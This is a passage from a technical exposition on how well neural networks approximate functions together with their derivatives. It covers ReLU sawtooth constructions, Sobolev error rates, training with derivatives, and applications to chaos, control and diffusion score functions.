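| Hidden layers | fixed number, at least two | two | fixed number |
| Error measure | Sobolev norms, average or largest error | largest error | largest error |
| Size for error ε | ε^(−d/(r−k)), slightly more for softplus if k ≥ 2 | ε^(−d/(r−k)) times a power of log(1/ε) | ε^(−d/(r−k)) |
| Bound on the weights | a power of 1/ε | a power of 1/ε | 1 |
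| Same network for every k | no | yes | yes |

Belomestny and colleagues list the depth in Gühring and Raslan's theorem as growing like log(1/ε), but Gühring and Raslan state that it is constant. In the last row, the "same network" has a different error for each k. With K pieces per input, the error is of order K^(−r) in value and K^(−(r−k)) in the k-th derivatives.

Belomestny and colleagues also dispute proofs in Hon and Yang's *Simultaneous Neural Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2021), which derives Sobolev error bounds for deep networks that use the ReLU or its square. They say that two of the proofs bound the slope of a composition by the slope of the outer function alone, although by the chain rule the inner function's slope matters too. They argue that the true slope grows like 1/δ, where δ is the width of thin strips along the edges of the patches, whereas Hon and Yang's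 bound doesn't depend on δ. They conclude that the error invalidates the proofs of the main results.

If they describe the step correctly, the argument has a gap, though the results could still be true. The objection refers to the 2021 preprint. Hon and Yang's paper appeared in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2022, and Li and Yang cite that version. The objection alone therefore doesn't show whether the published proofs are sound.

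### Why depth doesn't remove the curse of dimensionality

Depth reduces the network size needed to multiply inputs from exponential to linear in the number of inputs. But for the class that the three theorems cover, all functions with r bounded derivatives, the required size still grows like ε^(−d/(r−k)), the same exponent that shallow networks achieve.

Computing products with fewer neurons mainly improves the constant. For ten inputs, the second layer in the construction by De Ryck and colleagues has up to 6.3 million neurons per patch, because it multiplies 11 factors in a single layer. Multiplying them in pairs would take ten multiplications, or 40 neurons plus those needed to copy values between layers, but the number of patches would still be M¹⁰.

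The bit-counting argument of Gühring and Raslan applies at any depth, so this exponent is unavoidable if each weight has at most a constant times log₂(1/ε) bits. If the weights have unlimited precision, deep ReLU networks can achieve a smaller exponent for function values, but it is still proportional to d.

A small deep network can approximate the product of 20 inputs because the product has a simple structure that most functions lack. Rolnick and Tegmark point out that even among polynomials, most need a very large network at any depth, because a general polynomial of high degree in many inputs has many independent coefficients. They obtain large reductions in network size only for polynomials with few terms.

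Other functions with a suitable structure benefit too. *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* (2019) deals with functions built from two-input functions arranged in a tree, such as

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈))).

A deep network can approximate each of the seven functions separately and then compose the results. Each function has only two inputs, so approximating it takes about ε^(−2/(r−k)) neurons, and the chain-rule argument above controls the derivatives of the composition. Ignoring constants, for r − k = 2 and ε = 0.01 the deep network needs about 700 neurons, compared with 100 million for a general function of eight inputs. Both counts are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a shallow network needs 100 million neurons to approximate the composed function.

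### Functions on manifolds

The inputs can also have a simple structure. If they all lie on a curved surface inside a much larger space, the dimension of the surface can take the place of the number of inputs in the exponent. Zhou and Shi (2025), in *Expressive Power of Deep Networks on Manifolds*, proved this for values and derivatives together. They consider a compact, smooth manifold of dimension q inside a space with d coordinates, and targets with r ≥ 3 derivatives along the manifold. A network of constant depth with activation function max(0, t)^(r−1) and weights of at most 1 then reaches an error of ε in the derivatives up to order k with on the order of

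ε^(−q/(r−k))

nonzero weights.

For a two-dimensional surface in a space with 100 coordinates, with r − k = 2 and ε = 0.01, this is about 100 instead of 10¹⁰⁰, but the constant depends on the shape of the surface and the number of coordinates. The proof covers the manifold with finitely many overlapping pieces, flattens each into an ordinary q-dimensional region, and combines the approximations using a partition of unity.

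Zhou and Shi also prove a lower bound for constant-depth networks that matches the rate up to a logarithmic factor. The growth is therefore still exponential in q, so the theorem helps only if q is small.

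## What happens with ReLU, which has a kink?

The Taylor construction needs a bias where σ is smooth and its higher derivatives aren't zero. ReLU, max(0, t), has no such bias. It equals t to the right of zero and 0 to the left, so away from zero its Taylor expansion has no terms above first order.

### Where the finite differences fail

Try to build x² on [−1, 1] from three ReLU neurons with inner weights h, 0 and −h, as we did with softplus. With bias 1 and h below 1, every neuron stays on the sloping part, and the combination is

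(1 + hx) − 2 + (1 − hx) = 0.

With bias −1, every neuron outputs 0. With bias 0 the neurons do reach the kink, but then

[σ(hx) − 2σ(0) + σ(−hx)]/h² = |x|/h,

which has the wrong shape and grows without bound as h shrinks. A small inner weight makes softplus look like a parabola, but σ(hx) = hσ(x) for ReLU, so the kink looks the same at every scale.

ReLU networks are still dense for function values because ReLU isn't a polynomial. The kink doesn't prevent this, because Leshno and colleagues smooth a non-smooth σ before expanding it.

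### Slopes survive, curvature doesn't

A ReLU network divides its inputs into finitely many regions and is affine on each, so its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they don't exist. The second derivative of x² is 2, so the second derivative of any ReLU network is off by 2 almost everywhere, whatever the network's width or depth. ReLU networks therefore can't approximate any function in the C² norm unless it is affine.

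*Nearly Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep Super ReLU Networks on Sobolev Spaces* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that this matters for differential equations. Suppose we train a network u to satisfy u″ = 2 on [0, 1] with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, by penalising the squared error in the equation at sampled points. For a ReLU network, the computed u″ is 0 at every sampled point, so the penalty is always 4 and only the boundary values affect training. The line u(x) = x matches both boundary values but differs from the true solution, x², by up to 1/4.

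Strictly speaking, we can't use the C¹ norm either, just as we couldn't for the ramp function. But a ReLU network has a weak derivative, as |x| does, and the kinks don't affect Sobolev norms because they take up no length or volume. We can therefore measure the largest slope error away from the kinks. In this sense, Hornik's theorem extends to shallow ReLU networks for k = 1, a result that Gühring and colleagues credit to an earlier paper on training with derivatives. It can't extend to k = 2, because the slopes jump at the kinks and so, like the staircase, have no weak derivative.

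### Squaring with a sawtooth

With one input, the graph of a ReLU network is a polygonal line, and its accuracy depends on the number of pieces. If the network approximates x² on [0, 1] with M pieces, at least one piece covers an interval of length 1/M or more. The slope of x² changes by at least 2/M over that interval while the slope of the piece stays constant, so the slope error reaches at least 1/M. A shallow network with N neurons has at most N + 1 pieces, so keeping the slope error to 0.001 requires at least 999 neurons.

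A deep network can produce the pieces much more cheaply. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, starts from a single tooth made of three neurons,

g(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − 1/2) + 2σ(x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Since g runs through the interval [0, 1] twice, g(g(x)) has two teeth. Applying g s times gives a sawtooth g_s with 2^(s−1) teeth, from only 3s neurons.

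To approximate x², begin with the line x, which is correct at 0 and 1 and too high in between, by 1/4 at the midpoint. Subtracting g₁/4 corrects the midpoint and leaves two shorter pieces. Each is too high by 1/16 at its own midpoint, and the amount is the same for both because x² has the same curvature everywhere. Subtracting g₂/16 corrects both at once. After m steps we have

f_m(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4^m.

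For example, at x = 0.3 the first two sawtooths equal 0.6 and 0.8, so f₂(0.3) = 0.3 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1, compared with 0.3² = 0.09.

The function f_m has 2^m linear pieces of equal width that join points on the parabola. Its largest error in value is 2^(−2m−2), at the midpoint of each piece. On the piece from k/2^m to (k + 1)/2^m, the slope of f_m is (2k + 1)/2^m, while the slope of x² rises from 2k/2^m to (2k + 2)/2^m. The slope error is therefore at most 2^(−m), as Gühring and colleagues show. By the argument about M pieces, no polygonal line with 2^m pieces can do better.

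| m | Pieces | Largest error in value | Largest error in slope | Neurons, m layers | Neurons, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.0156 | 0.25 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.00024 | 0.031 | 15 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00098 | 30 | 1,024 |

The last column gives the number of neurons a shallow network needs to compute the same f_m. The count for the deep network assumes that every layer connects directly to the output, as Yarotsky does. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a version with connections only between neighbouring layers and at most five neurons per layer.

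The sawtooth g_s has slopes of ±2^s, so g_s/4^s has slopes of ±2^(−s), and the corrections to the slope halve at every step. The curvature never improves, because a larger m only divides the change in slope into more, smaller jumps. The slope of f_m jumps by 2^(1−m) at each of its 2^m − 1 kinks, and these jumps add up to almost 2, the total change in the slope of x².

The three-neuron softplus network had a fixed size and needed ever larger weights to become more accurate. This network gets deeper instead, and none of its weights exceeds 4. Reducing the error to 0.001 takes four steps for the values and ten for the slopes.

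At any fixed depth, the number of neurons must grow as the error ε shrinks. Yarotsky proves that a ReLU network with H hidden layers needs at least about ε^(−1/(2H)) neurons to approximate the values of any twice continuously differentiable function that isn't affine. Approximating the slopes of x² takes at least about ε^(−1/H) neurons, which follows from counting the network's linear pieces.

### From squares to smooth functions

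A squaring network also gives products. If x and y lie between −M and M, then

xy = 2M²[(|x + y|/2M)² − (|x|/2M)² − (|y|/2M)²],

and we can replace each square by f_m and each absolute value by two ReLU neurons. (Yarotsky's paper has the factor M²/8 instead of 2M², a slip that affects only the constants.) Since f_m(0) = 0, the network outputs exactly 0 whenever x or y is 0.

Repeated products give every polynomial, so a form of the two-step argument works again, with first derivatives in the weak sense. To count neurons, Gühring and colleagues use polynomials on small patches and blend them with bump functions. Four ReLU neurons can exactly represent a trapezoid-shaped bump in one variable. The network only approximates the product of a bump and a polynomial, but its output is exactly 0 where the bump is 0, so the polynomial from one patch contributes nothing on distant patches. The target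 functions may have only weak derivatives, which needn't have definite values at individual points, so the proof averages Taylor polynomials over a small ball.

Their theorem covers targets with d inputs and r ≥ 2 derivatives of bounded size. It measures the error in a Sobolev norm of order s, where s can be any number from 0 to 1. For every ε below 1/2, there is a ReLU network with at most

- c · log₂(ε^(−r/(r−s))) layers, and
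- c · ε^(−d/(r−s)) · log₂(ε^(−r/(r−s))) nonzero weights, and at most as many neurons,

that comes within ε of the target. The constant c doesn't depend on ε, and the same architecture works for all the targets, with different weights. For s = 0 and the largest error, this is a theorem of Yarotsky's about values. For s = 1 it covers the slopes as well.

A fractional order lies between the two. If e is the error, the norm of order s includes the largest value of |e(x) − e(y)|/|x − y|^s over all pairs of distinct points. This ratio penalises rapid changes in the error, but less severely than the slope does. For x² and m = 10, the norm of e is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for s = 0, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ for s = 1/2 and 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ for s = 1.

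### What matching the slopes costs

Because the exponent is d/(r − s), matching the slopes increases the count as much as losing one derivative of the target would. The table shows the counts for three inputs, r = 4 and ε = 0.01, without the constant c.

| Order s | ε^(−d/(r−s)) | With the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (values) | 32 | 210 |
| 1/2 | 52 | 390 |
| 1 (values and slopes) | 100 | 890 |

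Apart from the logarithm, the counts for s = 0 and s = 1 are the same as for smooth activation functions. Approximating the slopes as well as the values increases the count by an amount that depends heavily on r. With ten inputs and ε = 0.01, the main factor rises from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ if r = 2, but only from 100 to about 170 if r = 10.

For r = 2, depth isn't needed to reach this exponent. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* shows that ReLU networks of fixed depth can reproduce continuous piecewise linear functions on a triangulation, a division of the region into triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts. The number of neurons is proportional to the number of pieces. If the target has bounded second derivatives, interpolating it on a mesh with spacing ε gives a slope error of order ε and takes about ε^(−d) pieces. The mesh is no more accurate if the target has four derivatives.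 With three inputs and ε = 0.01, it still needs about a million pieces, while the deep network needs around 900 weights, ignoring constants. The deep network uses the extra smoothness by fitting many pieces into each patch.

Gühring and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If one architecture can approximate every target in the class to within ε, measured by the largest error, it has at least about

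ε^(−d/(2(r−k))) weights, for k = 0 or 1.

The exponent in this lower bound is half the one in the upper bound. In the example with three inputs, the lower bound guarantees only that matching the slopes takes at least on the order of 10 weights, while the construction uses 100 times a logarithm. Both exponents are proportional to d, so the curse of dimensionality remains under either bound.

### Very deep networks close the gap

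Yang, Yang and Xiang (2023), in *Nearly Optimal VC-Dimension and Pseudo-Dimension Bounds for Deep Neural Network Derivatives*, show that for slopes the lower bound has the right exponent if the network can be very deep. With width of order N log N and depth of order L log L, a ReLU network can reach an error in values and slopes of order

(NL)^(−2(r−1)/d).

If we fix N, the number of weights grows in proportion to the depth. Reaching an error of ε then takes about ε^(−d/(2(r−1))) weights, up to logarithmic factors.

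No ReLU network of this width and depth can achieve a better exponent. The proof uses the VC-dimension, which is the largest number of points at which a class of functions can produce every possible pattern of signs. The slopes of ReLU networks with width N and depth L have VC-dimension at most of order N²L², up to logarithms. A grid of small bumps with arbitrary signs gives targets whose slopes produce every pattern at about ε^(−d/(r−1)) points. Networks that approximate all these slopes closely enough must reproduce the patterns, so N²L² must be at least about that large, up to logarithms. Such a network has about N²L weights. When L grows only like log(1/ε), the number of weights must be at least about ε^(−d/(r−1)), up to logarithms, so the construction of Gühring and colleagues is nearly optimal for its depth.

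*Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022), which bounds errors in function values, calls these faster rates "super-convergence". They are possible because the digits of a single weight can store the polynomial coefficients for many patches, and later layers extract those digits one by one. By the Borsuk–Ulam argument, the network couldn't achieve these rates if its weights depended continuously on the target function.

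Extracting digits also works for derivatives, because the stored coefficients are constant on each patch and their derivatives there are zero. They cause problems only between patches, where the network has to switch quickly from one coefficient to the next. Yang, Yang and Xiang therefore use 2^d shifted grids and multiply the network for each grid by a function that is zero near that grid's patch edges.

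The network sizes in the improved result are far from practical. For three inputs, r = 4 and ε = 0.01, the rate alone would give NL = 10, but with N = 1 and L = 10 the theorem's explicit formulas allow a width of about 455,000 and a depth of about 472,000. The error also includes an unspecified constant.

*Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Nagler, 2026) removed the remaining logarithmic gaps for function values. Networks with bounded weights and, up to constants, width N and depth L reach an error of order (N²L² log N)^(−r/d), and no ReLU network of this size with such weights can do better. Super-convergence in values therefore doesn't require huge weights. The theorem doesn't cover slopes. Its proof handles the patch edges by taking the median of several shifted networks. The median's value is accurate when most of the networks are accurate, but as an inaccurate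 network's output crosses the others, the median can briefly coincide with that output and take on its slope.

### Second derivatives need another activation function

Some neurons must be smoother than ReLU to match second derivatives. The deep super ReLU networks of Yang, Wu and colleagues use ReLU in most layers and its square only in about the last log₂ L layers, where L is the network's depth. The early layers select the coefficients for each patch, and the last ones compute the polynomials and blend them smoothly. These networks match derivatives up to order k with about ε^(−d/(2(r−k))) parameters, up to logarithmic factors. Squaring in every layer could produce polynomials of degree 2^L, which makes training difficult.

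*Deep Neural Networks with General Activations* (2025) extends super-convergence to smoother activation functions by having them imitate ReLU. For the squared ReLU, the finite difference

[max(0, x)² − max(0, x − t)²]/(2t)

equals 0 for x ≤ 0 and x − t/2 for x ≥ t. For small t it is therefore close to ReLU in value everywhere, and has exactly the same slope outside the short interval from 0 to t. The constructions for ReLU then carry over, provided the network keeps its inputs away from that interval wherever the derivatives matter.

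### Limiting the weights

In September 2026, Li and Yang proved bounds on slope errors for ReLU networks with a limit on their path norm. The path norm is the total absolute value of the output weights multiplied by one factor for each hidden layer. That factor is the largest total absolute value of incoming weights and bias for any neuron in the layer, or 1 if that total is smaller than 1.

The two ways of computing f₁₀ show how much this measure depends on the architecture. The shallow version has 1,024 neurons, but its outer weights add up to just under 2 and its path norm is below 4. In the deep version, no weight exceeds 4, but every layer after the first multiplies the path norm by 9, so it reaches hundreds of millions after ten layers.

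For shallow networks with N neurons and path norm at most K, Li and Yang obtain an error of order

max{N^(−(r−1)/d), K^(−(r−1)/(q−r))}, where q = (d + 3)/2,

provided r is less than q. The first term is the rate already given for large enough weights, and the second is the price of the limit. With nine inputs and r = 3, an error of 0.1 takes about 32,000 neurons and a path norm of only about 32, ignoring constants. Shallow ReLU networks can therefore approximate slopes without the severe cancellation of the Taylor construction, at least for targets that aren't too smooth.

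The theorem for deep networks has no upper limit on r. If the network is wide enough, the largest error in values and slopes is of order K^(−(r−1)/(d+1)), regardless of how many more neurons or layers it has. But the same example then requires a path norm of about 100,000 and a width of about 30 billion. Li and Yang leave open whether deep networks can do better, and whether a shallow network can use more than (d + 3)/2 derivatives of the target.

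## Does a trained network inherit the guarantee?

The density theorems guarantee that good weights exist, but training has to find them from a finite set of examples. The usual method is least squares, which minimises the average squared error in the values,

L = (1/n) Σ (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², with i running from 1 to n,

where yᵢ is the value observed at xᵢ. This loss contains no derivatives. If a network fits the data exactly, adding the ripple sin(m²x)/m from the first section with m = 100 raises L by only about 0.00005, but changes the slope by up to 100. To get the derivatives right, something has to keep such ripples out of the trained network.

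### Least squares with growing networks

Gallant and White proved that least squares can recover the derivatives as well. If the numbers of hidden neurons and data points increase together, the fitted network converges to the target in a Sobolev norm with probability 1. The result also covers any architecture that contains the shallow network as a special case.

Their proof combines density in Sobolev norms with an earlier theorem of Gallant's about fitting ever larger families of functions. That theorem has four conditions:

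- The fit stays inside a compact set of functions, which usually means a fixed bound on some higher derivatives.
- The networks become dense in this set as they grow.
- The average squared error on the data converges uniformly to its expected value.
- Only the target itself minimises that expected value.

Density supplies the second condition, and the bound on higher derivatives in the first is what excludes ripples. Suppose the error e = g − f is at most δ in size on [0, 1], and its second derivative is at most B. If e has slope s at some point, then moving a distance h from that point changes e by at least |s|h − Bh²/2, and this change can't exceed 2δ. Choosing the best h gives

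|s| ≤ 2√(δB),

provided δ is at most B/16. With B = 10, values within 0.0001 of the target therefore force the slopes to within about 0.063. The ripple escapes this argument because its second derivative reaches m³.

McCaffrey and Gallant, in *Convergence Rates for Single Hidden Layer Feedforward Networks*, bounded how fast the network's values converge, but not how fast its derivatives do. With n data points, their bound on the root-mean-square error is close to order n^(−1/2) for very smooth targets.

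### Chaotic maps

Gallant and White tested their result on a chaotic map from the Mackey–Glass equation, a standard example of chaos with a time delay. Five hidden neurons were enough to approximate the map well.

The usual measure of chaos, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate. In a system that stays bounded, a positive exponent indicates chaos. For a map f of one variable, the exponent is the long-run average of log|f′(x)| along the trajectory. The map 4x(1 − x) has exponent log 2, or about 0.69. If a fitted map matched this map except for the ripple with m = 100, averaging the logarithm of its absolute slope along the observed trajectory would give about 3.9.

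McCaffrey, Ellner and colleagues (1990), in *Estimating Lyapunov Exponents with Nonparametric Regression*, warn that the squared error in the values can go to zero while the estimated derivatives stay wrong. They prove that if the derivatives converge, so does the estimated exponent. With several variables, the estimate multiplies the matrices of partial derivatives along the trajectory, and errors can compound. Their rigorous bound therefore holds only if the number of matrices grows no faster than order log n, although they conjecture that many more are safe.

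For their simulations, they fitted networks with seven logistic neurons to between 2,000 and 2,500 noise-free observations. One series came from the Hénon map,

x_t = 1 − 1.4x_{t−1}² + 0.3x_{t−2},

whose exponent is about 0.419. The other came from the Rössler equations, whose exponent is about 0.045. The network estimates were mostly within 5% of the true exponents, and they stayed accurate when the network received more past values than it needed. Splines fitted to nearby data points were also accurate, but only with the right number of past values. Two other methods did poorly on the Rössler series. When McCaffrey and colleagues added a little noise to the Hénon map, the networks still gave good estimates.

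They chose the number of past values by prediction error, which measures only the accuracy of the values. In all but one case, that number also gave the best estimate of the exponent, so the failure they warned about rarely appeared. But the Hénon map is a quadratic polynomial, and seven smooth neurons cannot easily produce fast ripples unless their weights are large.

Consistency also assumes that we have found the network with the lowest squared error. McCaffrey and colleagues had to discard spurious solutions at local minima by hand. Ellner, Nychka and Gallant (1992), in *LENNS, a program to estimate the dominant Lyapunov exponent*, report that the many local minima made fitting so slow that the program could handle only about 500 data points on the computers of the time. The method stayed in use despite these problems, and *Nonparametric Neural Network Estimation of Lyapunov Exponents*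 later derived the estimator's statistical distribution, which makes a formal test for chaos possible. In most cases, the paper strongly rejected chaos in daily stock returns.

### When there are no best weights

If we fix the size of the network, the lowest squared error may not exist. The three-neuron softplus network for x² has outer weights A, −2A and A, with A = 4/h², and an error of about h²x⁴/24. Averaged over [−1, 1], its squared error is about

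L = 1/(324A²).

We can make this as small as we like by increasing A, but no finite A makes it zero.

*SAD Neural Networks* turns this observation into a theorem about training. It studies gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent in which the weights θ move continuously in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

θ′(t) = −∇L(θ(t)).

SAD stands for "sublinear analytic definable". A sublinear function grows at most linearly. Definability, a condition from mathematical logic, excludes endless oscillation, so sine doesn't qualify. The logistic function, tanh, softplus and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) meet all three conditions.

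The first step is to show that a SAD network of fixed size can't exactly fit a polynomial of degree 2 or more, given enough data points. For one input, definability implies that the network and the polynomial can agree at no more than N isolated points, where N is the same for every choice of weights. If they agreed at more than N points, they would agree on a whole interval, which is impossible for the same reason as with softplus networks and x². With several inputs, the result holds for almost every choice of sufficiently many data points.

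The second step is the Taylor construction, which shows that the loss can still come arbitrarily close to zero. For a polynomial of degree n in d inputs, one hidden layer with C(n + d, d) − d neurons is enough if the output has a bias. This means two neurons for x² and 283 for a polynomial of degree 10 in three inputs. The network can have other hidden layers if each one before this layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and each one after it has at least as many as there are outputs.

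Under gradient flow in this setting, the weights either converge to a point where the gradient is zero or go to infinity. In both cases the loss converges to one of finitely many values. The lowest of these is zero, so once the loss falls below the second-lowest value, it must tend to zero. No finite weights give zero loss, so the weights must then go to infinity.

The theorem therefore applies only if the initial loss is already below some threshold ε, whose size it doesn't give. If the loss starts higher, the flow may converge to a poor solution with finite weights. The theorem also requires either enough data points or a data distribution with a suitably smooth density.

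The weights can grow very slowly. If we keep the softplus network in its three-neuron form and train only A by gradient flow, then A′ = 1/(162A³), so A grows like the fourth root of time. Reaching a value of A ten times larger takes 10,000 times as long. The full gradient flow can adjust the weights separately and may be faster.

The experiments in *SAD Neural Networks* used ordinary training instead of gradient flow. Networks with three hidden layers learned polynomials in one, two and four inputs, with five activation functions and 20 random starts for each. The weights grew as the loss approached zero, even though the starts weren't chosen to be good. The same happened when GELU networks learned solutions of the heat and Black–Scholes equations, and when they learned to classify handwritten digits. Nobody has proved divergence for these discrete steps, and a finite run can't show that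 the weights would grow forever. In practice, rounding would eventually stop the improvement.

A penalty on the weights prevents the divergence but limits the accuracy. Suppose we add λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. For the softplus network, this adds about 6λA², and the best A is then (1944λ)^(−1/4). With λ = 10⁻⁶, A is about 4.8 and the root-mean-square error is about 0.01. Reducing that error tenfold requires making λ 10,000 times smaller. ReLU networks don't need a penalty, because a best set of weights exists for them.

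Even when the loss goes to zero, the derivatives need not converge. With finitely many data points, the loss doesn't restrict the network between them. With a continuous distribution, definability rules out a growing number of ripples, but the single steep logistic neuron from the first section can still make the slope wrong near one point while barely raising the loss. Since the weights are unbounded, so are the higher derivatives, and the compactness condition of Gallant's theorem fails.

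### Adding the derivatives to the loss

If we know the target's derivatives, we can train on them directly. Czarnecki and colleagues proposed this in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017). In its simplest form, the loss is

L = (1/n) Σ [(g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))² + |∇g(xᵢ) − ∇f(xᵢ)|²].

The ripple with m = 100 adds about 5,000 to this loss instead of 0.00005. Each data point now supplies d + 1 numbers instead of one. The derivatives are easy to get when the target is itself a neural network, for example, when we train a small network to copy a large one.

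Czarnecki and colleagues trained networks on derivatives as well as values to fit standard test functions from optimisation, copy the behaviour of a trained Atari player, and predict gradients for other networks. In all three tasks, these networks were more accurate and generalised better than networks trained on values alone. The density theorem for ReLU slopes also comes from their paper.

Flake and Pearlmutter had already published J-prop, an efficient algorithm for training on properties of a network's partial derivatives. It requires a twice differentiable model, because training differentiates those derivatives again with respect to the weights. For a ReLU neuron aσ(wx + b), the slope is either aw or 0, so its derivative with respect to b is zero except at the kink. The slope term in the loss therefore provides no direct information about where gradient descent should move the kinks.

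Sobolev training still compares the network with its target only at the data points. If the points lie on a grid with spacing 1/n, the function sin²(πnx)/n and its slope are both 0 at every point, but the slope reaches π between them. Adding this function to a perfect fit leaves the loss at zero. Its second derivative grows with n, so a bound on second derivatives would again exclude it for large n. The VC-dimension bounds for the slopes of ReLU networks also limit how much a loss that includes derivatives can differ between the training points and the whole distribution.

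Adding slopes to the loss doesn't guarantee that a best set of weights exists, either. For a polynomial target and a SAD network, the error in the values alone keeps the loss above zero, but the Taylor construction can bring both the value and slope terms as close to zero as we like.

### Learning to control a system

Some recent proofs use density in C^k as one step in a longer argument. In control theory, for example, we might want to steer a system back to rest at the lowest total cost. The value function V(y) is the lowest cost achievable from state y. The best control depends on the gradient of V, so an accurate approximation to V with inaccurate slopes would give the wrong control.

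*Semiglobal optimal feedback stabilization of autonomous systems via deep neural network approximation* trains a network to represent the feedback law F, which maps the current state to a control, instead of learning V. The loss is the average cost over a set of starting states plus a regularisation term.

The slopes of F matter too. Take the system y′ = y + u with cost

½ ∫ (y² + u²/3) dt,

integrated over all future time. The best feedback law is u = −3y, which gives y′ = −2y and returns the system to 0. Now add the ripple with m = 100 to this law, so that the control is never off by more than 0.01. A system that starts at y = 1 gets stuck at about y = 0.0046 and needs a constant control to stay there. Because the cost accumulates forever, it is infinite.

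Closeness in the C¹ norm prevents this, because a small enough slope error at y = 0 can't turn attraction into repulsion. The proof uses a C¹ density theorem that also bounds the network's coefficients. The paper uses this theorem to show that optimal networks exist and that the performance of their feedback laws converges to the best possible.

The rest of the argument requires the control problem to meet several conditions. The system's equations must be smooth, an optimal feedback law must exist near all the starting states, and the resulting trajectories must depend smoothly on where they start. The overall size of each trajectory must also be at most a fixed multiple of its starting distance from rest. The optimal law must have a Lipschitz continuous first derivative. When that law comes from V, this essentially requires V to have two well-behaved derivatives in the directions the control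 can affect. The convergence result concerns optimal networks and does not establish that training finds one.

### Solving the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation

The value function of a control problem satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, which contains second derivatives when the system is subject to random noise. One way to solve the equation is to train a network to make the residual, the amount by which the network violates the equation, small at randomly chosen points.

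Nakano (2026), in *Convergence of kernel and neural-network methods*, proved that this method converges for smooth, bounded activation functions such as tanh. The proof first uses density to show that, if the true solution is smooth enough, some network approximates both it and its derivatives, and therefore has a small residual. To construct this network, Nakano takes a shallow network from the classical theorems and adds layers using the finite difference that copies a value.

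This step gives no control over the network's width or weights, as Nakano notes, so the rest of the proof needs further assumptions. It assumes that training finds weights whose loss is nearly the lowest possible, and that the network's derivatives up to some order s stay below a fixed bound in a root-mean-square sense. For d state variables, s must be greater than 3 + (d + 1)/2, so it must be at least five for two state variables and nine for ten.

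Nakano uses the bound on the derivatives to show that a small average residual implies a small residual everywhere. If the residual has height M at some point and slope at most B, it is still at least M/2 at every point within a distance M/(2B). A tall spike therefore has a minimum width and must contribute to the average. The largest residual is bounded by roughly the loss to the power 1/(d + 3), where d is the number of state variables, so the loss needed for a given improvement shrinks rapidly as d grows. Reducing the bound tenfold requires a loss 100,000 times smaller for two state variables and 10 trillion times smaller for ten.

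The number of sample points must grow faster than the square of the width, but depends only logarithmically on the size of the weights. This helps because the Taylor construction needs very large weights. Such weights could also make the network take extreme values outside the region where we sample. Nakano uses the system's random dynamics to show that the system rarely leaves a large region. The probability of leaving falls so quickly with the region's size R that R only needs to grow like the square root of the logarithm of the size of the weights.

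The density step fails if the true value function has kinks, which it can. The convergence theorem assumes that the value function has no kinks and that it and its derivatives decay suitably at infinity. For tanh networks with two hidden layers, Nakano can replace the density theorem with the explicit rates of De Ryck and colleagues, but these rates reintroduce the curse of dimensionality.

### Score functions

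The general theorems are too weak for some applications. Diffusion models, which generate images and sound, rely on the score, the gradient of the logarithm of the data's probability density. Some of the faster methods for sampling from these models need both the score and its first derivatives to be accurate.

Yakovlev and Puchkin (2025), in *Simultaneous Approximation of the Score Function and Its Derivatives*, proved that GELU networks can match the score together with its derivatives up to any chosen order. They assume that each data point has the form

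X = g(U) + τZ,

where U is a random point in a d-dimensional cube, g is a smooth map into a space with D coordinates, and Z is Gaussian noise. The number d can be much smaller than D. At a point y, the score is then (f(y) − y)/τ², where f(y) is the average of the noise-free point g(U) given that we observed y. The noise makes f infinitely differentiable even if g has only β derivatives.

To reach a root-mean-square error of order ε^β in the score and its derivatives, their network needs about ε^(−d) nonzero weights, up to logarithms and factors that don't depend on ε, so the exponent contains d instead of D. Yakovlev and Puchkin point out that general approximation theorems don't give this result. Even when applied with the smoothness of the score, those theorems give a network size of about (D log(1/ε))^D, ignoring the dependence on the number of derivatives. They also cover only a bounded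 region, while Gaussian noise can put data anywhere. The proof therefore uses the explicit formula for f and approximates its products, exponentials and quotients with networks.

The omitted factors are very large. For d = 2, β = 3 and τ = 0.1, the bound on the number of weights includes a factor of 10⁷², and with D = 10 the bound on the logarithm of the largest weight is at least of order 10⁸. Double precision can't represent a number whose natural logarithm exceeds about 710. The theorem establishes how the network size depends on ε, but not whether training on samples would find the weights.
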